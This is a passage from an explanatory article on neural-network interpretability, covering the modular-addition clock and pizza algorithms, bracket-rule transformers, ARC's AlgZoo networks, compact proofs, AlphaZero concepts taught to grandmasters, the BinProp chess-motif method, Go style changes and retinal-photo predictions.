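1. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and represent b in the same way. Adding 113 to a number moves its point k times around the circle and back to where it started, so the remainder takes care of itself.
2. Combine the two points into the point for a + b, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
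3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. Add up the results for all the frequencies to get the score for c.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores of three possible answers to 100 + 50, with equal weight for each frequency. (The real network weights them somewhat unequally.)

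| Frequency | c = 37 (correct) | c = 38 | c = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

At frequency 14 alone, 45 scores almost as well as the correct answer, 37. The other frequencies separate the two, because all the waves peak together only at 37.

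A sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove or replace part of a network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. In the layer of neurons, ten directions carry the sines and cosines of a + b. Keeping only those directions halved the error, and deleting them made the network worse than random guessing. Nanda and colleagues then replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short trigonometric formulas, which increased the error by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

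This explanation let Nanda and colleagues track how much the network relied on the five frequencies. They found that the rotation method formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. Performance jumped afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers, so for thousands of passes the network contained a general method that its answers to new pairs did not reveal.

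### Whether that explanation is complete

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition that way. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, arguing that the 2023 work described the neuron layer's inputs and outputs but not how the neurons turn one into the other. The identities in step 2 require multiplication, but these neurons don't multiply their inputs together. Each one computes a weighted sum and applies ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

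Yip and colleagues studied a variant that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 59 and always gives them equal attention. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had found in 2023 that such networks average the two points on the circle. They called this the "pizza" algorithm and the original method the "clock". The average lies in the direction of the angle w(a+b)/2, so the neurons have to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input and confirmed that the neurons do this, but the test doesn't explain how.

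The answer is that the neurons carry out numerical integration. Each neuron has its own phase φ, and its contribution to a score is the area of a narrow rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side has the same form as step 3 of the clock.

Yip and colleagues also explained why a pizza network's scores fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). When a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and gives only a weak signal, so the pizza formula predicts weaker scores for those pairs, while the clock formula does not. Faint secondary waves, which could be dismissed as noise, strengthen the correct answer for those pairs. They occur at twice each neuron's main frequency.

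Researchers also disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in every set. In the table above, frequency 14 leaves both 37 and 45, and frequency 35 rules out 45. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. Two researchers could therefore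 agree on what every weight does but disagree about whether two networks use the same algorithm, because they differ on how much detail an algorithm includes.

Multiplication modulo 113 looked much harder to explain, because earlier researchers had found waves of every frequency in networks that do it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this to the wrong choice of coordinates. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of one fixed number, so a network can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. If researchers order the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain and the clock reappears. The black and white labels in Othello hid a simple representation in the same way.

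### Equal accuracy with different rules

In modular addition, the pairs left out of training are a fair test because they obey the same rule as the rest. Training data often fit more than one rule, however, and then networks with equal accuracy can behave differently on new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created such a case by training 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data:

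- Counting: accept a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Nesting: also require that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The string "())(" satisfies the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but it breaks the nesting rule because its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

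The networks had one to three layers and differed in their training settings, random starting weights and order of training data. All got at least 99% of ordinary strings right. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings like "())(". Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, close to what the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. On ordinary strings that shortcut would wrongly accept half of the bad ones, so these networks must have used something else there. Most of the rest fell in between.

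Li and colleagues tried to use a network's attention patterns on ordinary strings to predict which rule it would follow. An attention head assigns a weight to each position in the string, which determines how much information it takes from there. They looked for heads whose weights separate the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far from all the others. In "())(", only the third position meets this condition. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the test strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of the test strings had no such head.

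They also measured how often a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't, where guessing scores 0.5. A predictor using the heads scored 0.85. One using only the training settings scored 0.95, because settings such as the number of layers strongly affect which rule a network learns. But on combinations of settings the predictors had not seen, the settings-only predictor scored 0.54 and the one using the heads scored 0.73.

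Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing all heads to spread their attention evenly. Networks then followed the rule less if they had heads that consistently favour the positions that break it, but more if they had heads that favour one kind of position or the other depending on the last bracket. So the second type of head works against the nesting rule, even though its presence is a sign that a network follows the rule.

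These heads can predict that a network has learned the nesting rule without causing it to follow the rule, because the prediction comes from comparing different networks, while ablation compares a network with an altered copy of itself. Networks that learned the rule also tended to develop these heads. Li and colleagues suspect that the second type of head is a side effect of learning the rule, or that it malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. The ablation result appears when they sort the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they sort them by their behaviour on ordinary strings instead, ablating either type tends to weaken the nesting rule, and a quarter of the second type become the first type on the test strings.

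Ablations lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so testing on those strings alone would have shown almost none of this. In a second experiment, with 79 networks that turn English statements into questions, a certain type of head again predicted which rule a network followed, but ablating it had almost no effect.

The bracket study shows that an unfaithful explanation can still give good predictions. But to show this, Li and colleagues needed hundreds of networks and knew both rules in advance. Someone who knows the rules and has only one network can test it on "())(". Attention patterns would be most useful when nobody has thought of the input that separates the rules, but that is also when it is harder to know which patterns to look for.

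### From 10 parameters to 432

In the work on modular addition, researchers decided for themselves when an explanation was complete. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, proposed a numerical standard and a set of networks to try it on. The set, called *AlgZoo*, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied longest are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

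These networks read the list one number at a time and update d hidden values after each:

new h = ReLU(Wh + ux)

Here h is the list of hidden values, x is the latest number, and W and u are weights. At the end, further weights turn h into a score for each position. A network for lists of n numbers has d² + d + nd parameters.

ARC counts something as an explanation only if it yields an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights instead of running the network on examples. ARC then checks whether the estimate is at least as precise as testing random examples with the same amount of computing. A second, stricter test, "surprise accounting", adds up, in bits, every fact about the weights that the explanation relies on and that could easily have been otherwise, plus whatever remains surprising about the accuracy. ARC considers the network fully understood if the total is no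 larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it.

The simplest network ARC describes has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x and then y, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand. After the network reads both numbers, one hidden value is y − x and the other is x − y, with any negative result replaced by zero. Subtracting one hidden value from the other shows which number is smaller.

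The trained version does almost the same, but it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC showed that its decision depends on a weighted difference of x and y, with different weights in different regions of the plane. In most regions the weights favour the right answer. In two regions they need to be equal, and they match to within about one part in 2¹¹. This small mismatch causes the mistakes, and the calculated error rate is almost exactly the measured one. The calculation uses 14 bits of facts about the sizes and signs of the weights, 4 bits about which weight is larger in four regions, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities. Training plausibly needed the same total, 40 bits, to select this network, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this full understanding.

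This analysis checks the regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a network with 32 parameters and lists of three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. Its estimate roughly matched random testing. ARC is less sure about this network, but thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands it.

The next network that ARC worked on seriously has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could interpret five of its 16 hidden values. One is approximately the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others involve the same maximum with a different number excluded. These values are useful because excluding a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is right 99% of the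 time, but it has 22 hidden values instead of 16.

The other 11 hidden values are mostly tangled together, and the small errors in ARC's approximations add up. ARC has no estimate of this network's accuracy that matches random testing and would consider one a major research breakthrough. Without one, ARC does not accept its description of the five values as an explanation of the network.

One reader of ARC's post then described four of the hidden values with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula fitted very well (R² of 0.992), but the reader had not examined most of the other values and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position. Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the hidden values trace a spiral over time and that the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position.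 ARC asked whether Keane could use this to estimate accuracy, deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with a way to reduce the network to ordinary linear steps once the active neurons are known, but was unsure whether this met the request.

### Compact proofs

An explanation can also support a mathematical proof that a network is accurate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers attend more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one) and copy the number that gets the most attention.

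Anyone can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on every input, in this case about 17 million lists. This proof is extremely long and requires no understanding of the network. An explanation can shorten it by showing that many inputs need no separate check. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that if one of these transformers is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more complicated ones. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case. The table gives the average accuracy that each of four types of proof guarantees.

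| What the proof uses | Computing steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but running every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The separation of the network into parts | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| The fuller explanation, with cruder treatment of some parts | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| The fuller explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

A shorter proof needs more understanding but usually guarantees less, because the explanation simplifies the network. Between proofs of the same length, a better explanation gives a better guarantee. The last two rows differ because the last one uses the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary with some of the inputs. Gross and colleagues found the same relationship across networks, proving higher accuracy for those whose attention scores more closely matched their simplified description.

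According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers can apply this test to any explanation in terms of internal causes, however they arrived at it, and accurate, simple explanations do better on it. The test is severe, because each simplification leaves a small error that looks like noise, and a proof must assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way. In one attempt, the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

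Yip and colleagues met the same problem in modular addition, a textbook case of a solved network. The neurons act as rectangles that approximate an integral with an error of 3% to 5%, but the best upper limits they could prove on that error without running every input were between 48% and 70%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel out.

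### Complete understanding or useful understanding

ARC published its networks during a debate between an "ambitious" programme, which seeks complete explanations, and a "pragmatic" one, which seeks partial but useful explanations. ARC sides with the ambitious programme, but argues that ambitious researchers have put too much effort into "partially understanding incredibly complex models" and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so a full explanation of such a model would have to cover those tasks too. ARC thinks explaining a few hundred parameters has to become easy before anyone can expect to explain billions.

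Yip and colleagues argue that complete explanations matter because a layer that nobody has explained could contain behaviour that nobody has noticed. A partial explanation therefore can't support a worst-case guarantee and is a weak basis for detecting anomalies. The faint secondary waves in their networks are a harmless example of a mechanism that researchers might have missed if they had stopped looking sooner.

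In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability by the decisions people make because of it. They want researchers to name a specific action, try it on realistic models and compare it with simpler methods. In one benchmark they cite, two simpler methods, prompting and further training, often controlled language models better than methods based on the models' internals. They consider small networks valuable as controlled test cases but warn that the findings may not carry over to realistic ones. They also cite earlier calls for demonstrable results beyond understanding, including one from 2025 by Nanda, who led the work on modular addition.

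The two sides agree on more than one would expect from their labels. Orgad and colleagues don't want exploratory research to stop, and they doubt anyone could credibly claim a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. The sides differ mainly over what to do while complete explanations are out of reach. The pragmatic answer is that even partial insights can rule out hypotheses and suggest repairs, and that a repair that works is evidence the insight was real. The bracket study supports this up to a point, since an incomplete account of the heads was enough to predict behaviour. It also shows the risk of acting on such an account, because anyone who had tried to strengthen the nesting rule by strengthening the second type of head would probably have weakened the rule.

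Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a network's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, a condition that applies to both programmes. They imagine a translation model whose training data mention no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that causes the model to produce masculine words could represent "doctor" or "male", and more data of the same kind couldn't settle which. Only the first reading would mean that the model infers gender from profession. As with the brackets, researchers need an input that would activate the neuron under one reading but not the other.

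AlgZoo is good evidence that complete understanding is still a long way off, but it can't show whether the goal is worth the effort. Most of the networks in this debate also do tasks that people already know how to do. In one case, though, researchers extracted new chess concepts from a network and taught them to human players. Orgad and colleagues count this among the validated successes of interpretability.

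## What AlphaZero knows about chess and what grandmasters could learn from it

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess from the rules and by playing against itself, without any human games. It became stronger than any person, so it may have learned things about chess that no person knows. This is easier to check in chess than in science or medicine, because players have written down their ideas for centuries and strong programs can test whether a move works.

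Part of AlphaZero's strength is calculation. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure then uses these outputs to explore thousands of continuations before choosing a move. People can't calculate that much, but they might be able to learn an idea the network uses to judge positions.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues decoded many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. A revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), appeared in PNAS.

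### Searching for a concept that has no name

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the network's activations, as a linear probe does. They had no labels to train a probe with, so they used AlphaZero's choice of moves instead. From 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself, they took the 3,974 positions in which the final version chose a different move from an earlier version rated 75 points lower on the Elo scale of playing strength. If an idea explains such a difference, AlphaZero learned it late, when it was already very strong.

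In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues look for a list of weights, v, that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every t up to T

Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻(t) for those after t moves of a rejected line, and T is 5 or 10. The weighted sum v·z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. For something AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The minimisation pushes most weights to zero, so the vector contains little besides the concept. The problem is convex, so standard software can reliably find the best solution. A vector of zeros would also meet the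 conditions as written, so a working version has to require some minimum difference.

As an example, suppose a layer had only three numbers:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 3, 4) | (0, 2, −3) |
| After move 2 | (1, 6, 2) | (3, 4, 1) | (−2, 2, 1) |

Only the second number is higher in the preferred line both times, so the vector (0, 1, 0) meets both conditions with a single non-zero weight.

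The layer that Schut and colleagues mainly used has 16,384 numbers, and the vector has a weight for each. With so many weights and so few conditions, some vector will nearly always fit, even if no concept distinguishes the lines. That vector may fit only one position or track which side is winning. The method worked on concepts that people had already labelled. On new examples, the conditions held 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes from a set of training puzzles, and 76% for features that the chess program Stockfish calculates. Nobody can run this check on an unlabelled vector, so Schut and colleagues used two filters.

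One filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the same vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one. They chose as the student the latest saved version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes, then counted how often the two agreed on the others. Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

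The other filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. For each set, they computed basis vectors, which are directions that can be combined to reproduce the network's activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's basis vectors reproduced the concept's vector with a smaller error than the human ones did, no matter how many basis vectors they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

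A pattern that passes the novelty filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but people may still have thought of it. A grandmaster may know the idea but rarely get to use it, or may avoid it because it is too risky for someone who can't calculate as far as AlphaZero.

### Four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Kramnik had co-written the 2022 paper on AlphaZero's chess knowledge, so he was already familiar with its style of play.

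Each grandmaster worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first had two hours to choose moves and write down their thoughts. They then had an hour to study the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculated lines. Finally, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each grandmaster saw about 24 to 32 different positions, because the total of 36 to 48 puzzles per person counts the first set twice.

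| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives 44% for the fourth grandmaster's second score, which corresponds to 7 of 16. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

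### The bishop that stops on the way

In one of the puzzles the grandmasters learned from, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that brings the bishop into play near the centre. Chess notation names squares by column (a to h) and row (1 to 8), so 9.Be3 means that White's ninth move puts a bishop on e3. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead, and the bishop retreats to e3 if Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop then reaches the same square, but White has used an extra move and Black has a pawn on h6.

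That pawn matters because of a surprising continuation. After 9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3, Black castles and the two sides exchange knights on d4. White's queen then captures the black pawn left there. Black moves the other knight to g4, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. White leaves the queen where it is and captures the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

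White gives up the queen, which players value at about nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth about six together. White then keeps bringing out pieces, with no immediate attack to justify the loss. According to Schut and colleagues, White is still better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If White plays 9.Be3 at once and the same moves follow, the pawn is not on h6 and White is losing.

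After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever" because, with a black pawn on h6, Black's plan of advancing another pawn to f5 works less well and White's pawns have a target on the kingside. The comment doesn't mention the queen sacrifice. AlphaZero's main line doesn't include it either, because Black exchanges knights before moving the pawn to h6.

The same vector picked out a very different position, in which AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, and later pushes a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's pieces and restricting the opponent's while exploiting tactical weaknesses, but concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They also linked the vector statistically to named concepts, such as "space" and "recapture", but this helps only a little because 29% of all possible links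 between concepts were significant. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's four moves beforehand and two of four afterwards.

### How much the scores can show

A grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's comments did not give wrong reasoning. Schut and colleagues discarded positions in which AlphaZero's evaluation looked unreliable, but they did not require its move to be clearly better than the alternatives. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero forced the draw at once. The grandmaster objected that other moves also draw and give a human opponent chances to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". In another position, AlphaZero's rook move was one of many equally good moves. A higher score therefore means closer agreement with AlphaZero, which usually but not always means better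 chess.

The numbers are also very small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero. A cruder test counts only whether each change was a gain or a loss. If the two were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

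More importantly, the grandmasters had no control group. Some of the student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's lines for random positions or took the second test without studying any lines. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with this kind of puzzle, or from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but argue that players at this level look for moves that aren't obvious anyway. They call the study a proof of concept. The study could also understate what the grandmasters learned, because in the last phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

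One concept involved gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn. Before studying the concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on it, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle because it seemed to let Black keep the extra material. This failure may mean that four examples are too few to overcome a habit, or that the vector does not correspond to anything a person can learn.

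### Better moves, true principles and the engine's reason

A player who studies an engine can gain three things. They may improve from examples, finding more of the engine's moves without being able to say what changed. They may learn a true principle, such as that the queen sacrifice works if Black's pawn is on h6 and fails otherwise. Or they may learn what in the engine's computation led it to choose the move.

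The grandmasters' scores are evidence that they improved from examples. The principle about h6 is true as far as the engine's analysis shows, and anyone can check it by undoing the pawn move and playing on. This explains how the position works, but it doesn't establish why AlphaZero chose 9.Bg5. AlphaZero may have chosen it because of the main line, in which nobody sacrifices a queen.

To find out why AlphaZero favours 9.Bg5, researchers would have to change its activations, for example by weakening the concept vector and checking whether the network still favours the move. Schut and colleagues did something similar with strategic themes that people had already named. When they shifted the activations towards a theme's vector, the network's first choice matched the puzzle's solution more often, especially for vectors that had done well on new examples. This is good evidence that the network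 uses those vectors. However, the experiment covered only textbook themes, not the new concepts that the grandmasters studied. It also left out the search, which might have found a move like 9.Bg5 by calculation even if the network had given it a low probability.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) avoided that complication by studying a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes reached up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deep ones. On Chess960, a variant in which the back-rank pieces start in a random order, the accuracy of their best type of probe fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. They conclude that the deeper layers represent positions in an "alien" way and that the network relies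 on memorised patterns.

The results may have more ordinary explanations. A layer near the output may no longer need a description of the board. It may also encode the same concept in a form that these probes can't detect, as happened with the black and white labels in Othello. And a probe trained on ordinary positions may fail on unusual ones even if the network doesn't. Still, the study makes it less likely that familiar concepts alone will explain how a strong network gets from a position to a move.

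### Explanations that have to survive near misses

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) starts from descriptions, which Schut and colleagues' vectors lacked, and does not examine the engine's internals. Press and Golubev asked language models to explain why Stockfish 18, the strongest chess engine at the time, rates one move above another. Each explanation consists of motifs, which are short programs that check whether a statement such as "the player to move has more material" is true of a position.

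They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps an advantage of about one pawn and another move loses it. From each they had Stockfish play on in several ways to produce three kinds of positions:

- positives, which follow the best move and keep the advantage;
- negatives, which follow the weaker move;
- nearby negatives, which follow the best move but lose the advantage through a later mistake.

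A good motif is true of the positives and false of the rest. The language model proposes motifs from four positives and four negatives. Press and Golubev then test each motif on eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight new nearby negatives, which share most of their moves with a positive. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies, so a motif that is right about every positive and negative but wrong about every nearby negative scores zero. In one of their examples, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the positives from the negatives, but it is also true of a nearby negative in which the advantage has gone.

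Models that explained the moves directly did badly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. In one case, its motif was that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. This fit the examples it had seen but also fit every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, makes the model build a collection of general motifs before it explains any particular move. They assembled 100,000 positions in which the player to move is winning and 100,000 in which that player is losing. The procedure then repeats the following steps 100 times:

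1. The language model proposes a motif and writes the program for it.
2. The system runs the program on all the positions and calculates Δ, the share of winning positions where the motif is true minus the share of losing ones. Having more material is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points.
3. The system rejects the motif if Δ is one point or less. It also rejects it if more than 70% of the winning positions where it is true already fall under an existing motif, unless the new one has a higher Δ and can replace the old one.
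4. The model sees the result, often with positions where the motif failed, and tries again.

To explain a move, BinProp checks the collected motifs against the eight example positions. A motif's fit is the share of positives where it is true or the share of negatives where it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp ranks motifs by Δ times fit and picks the top three. For example, if the motif "having more material" were true in three of the four positives and false in all four negatives, its fit would be 0.75 and its score 0.56 × 0.75 = 0.42. A language model then turns the chosen motifs into ordinary sentences.

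| Model | Direct explanation | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Average of all eight models | 7.9% | 23.5% |

The method improved every model's score. The scores are useful for comparing methods, but a score of 29.6% doesn't mean that an explanation captures 29.6% of what matters. Because only the lowest of three accuracies counts, a program that tossed a coin for each position would average about 35%, more than any of the models. Real motifs tend to give the same answer for similar boards, so they often get a whole group wrong and score zero.

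It is also unclear which part of BinProp helps. In shorter runs with about the same amount of text, three of the four best models scored higher when they proposed motifs without feedback. Claude Fable 5 scored 16.0% without feedback and 10.5% with it, though Press and Golubev ran each version only once. The check against the example positions clearly matters. When they ranked motifs by Δ alone, dropping that check cut one model's score, Qwen3.5's, from 17.8% to 1.6%.

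Fifteen titled chess masters compared the two kinds of explanation without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 judgements (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%). Since the interval includes 50%, the masters may have had no real preference. On questions where at least 75% of the masters agreed, they preferred the explanation with the higher score 68.4% of the time (interval 51.4% to 84.0%). This is modest evidence that the score tracks something experts value. Nobody tested whether the masters found better moves afterwards, so we can't tell from this study whether BinProp meets Michie's criterion for teaching.

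The score also doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's own reasoning, as Press and Golubev state, because BinProp uses only Stockfish's moves and evaluations. The language model is explaining another program's choice. A motif such as an exposed king could reliably predict a good evaluation even if nothing in Stockfish represents it, just as attention heads in the bracket networks predicted a rule without carrying it out. A perfect score would establish that a principle is true of a set of positions, but not that the engine used it.

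Some evidence suggests that the motifs contain chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built very simple position evaluators from random sets of ten motifs. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets more often matched Stockfish's choice of the better of two continuations (correlation 0.66). BinProp also raised the scores of all eight models in Go, and Claude Fable 5's score rose from 15.9% to 31.4%.

### What Go players have taken from engines

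Go provides a larger but less controlled record of people learning from machines. Two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory, and can capture groups of stones by enclosing them. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals have since trained daily with neural engines. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies that link exposure to AI with better and more original moves, but also with convergence on fewer patterns. Professional openings changed quickly after AlphaGo and then stabilised.

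Cerioli and colleagues measured a broader feature of style, which they call strategic tension. Tension is high when a single move can affect the fate of several areas at once. To measure it, they use the engine KataGo to estimate who will end up owning each point on the board, then add a stone at a random empty point and record how the estimates change. If the estimates for two groups or contested areas shift together, the two are linked, more strongly if they are close. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which grows when many areas depend on one another. It equals w for two areas joined by a link of strength w, and 2w for three areas all joined to one another by such links.

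In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension stayed fairly level until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. It came close to the tension in games between neural engines. General improvement in play is unlikely to explain the rise, because tension falls as skill rises across player ranks. Beginners' games have the highest tension because they involve many crowded local fights.

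Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from AI, but their data can't establish that. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo. They point out that Go programs using a new search method had appeared by then, but those programs couldn't yet beat top professionals, so it is less clear why professionals would have imitated them. Changes in the mix of players and tournaments could also have contributed. The peak just after AlphaGo fits their explanation better, especially since openings changed fastest around then.

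Even if professionals learned this style from engines, we can't tell from the games whether they learned a principle or copied moves. Their mistakes suggest that they have adopted the engines' positions more fully than they have acquired the skill to play them. In balanced games, human error rates rise through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulate, while the engines in the comparison continue to make few errors.

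## Predictions from eye photographs and proteins that specialists could not explain

Anyone can check an idea about chess by playing on from the position with a strong program, but checking an idea in medicine or biology takes new patients or laboratory experiments. One well-known case involves photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors have examined living retinas since the mid-1800s, but they did not know that men's and women's retinas look different.

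At Google, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Given one random photograph from a man and one from a woman, the networks gave the man's the higher score for "male" 97% of the time. This measure is called the AUC, and random guessing gives 50%. The result was the same for 12,026 new patients in Britain and 999 in the United States. In the British group, the networks also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. They were much worse at recognising smokers, with an AUC of 71%.

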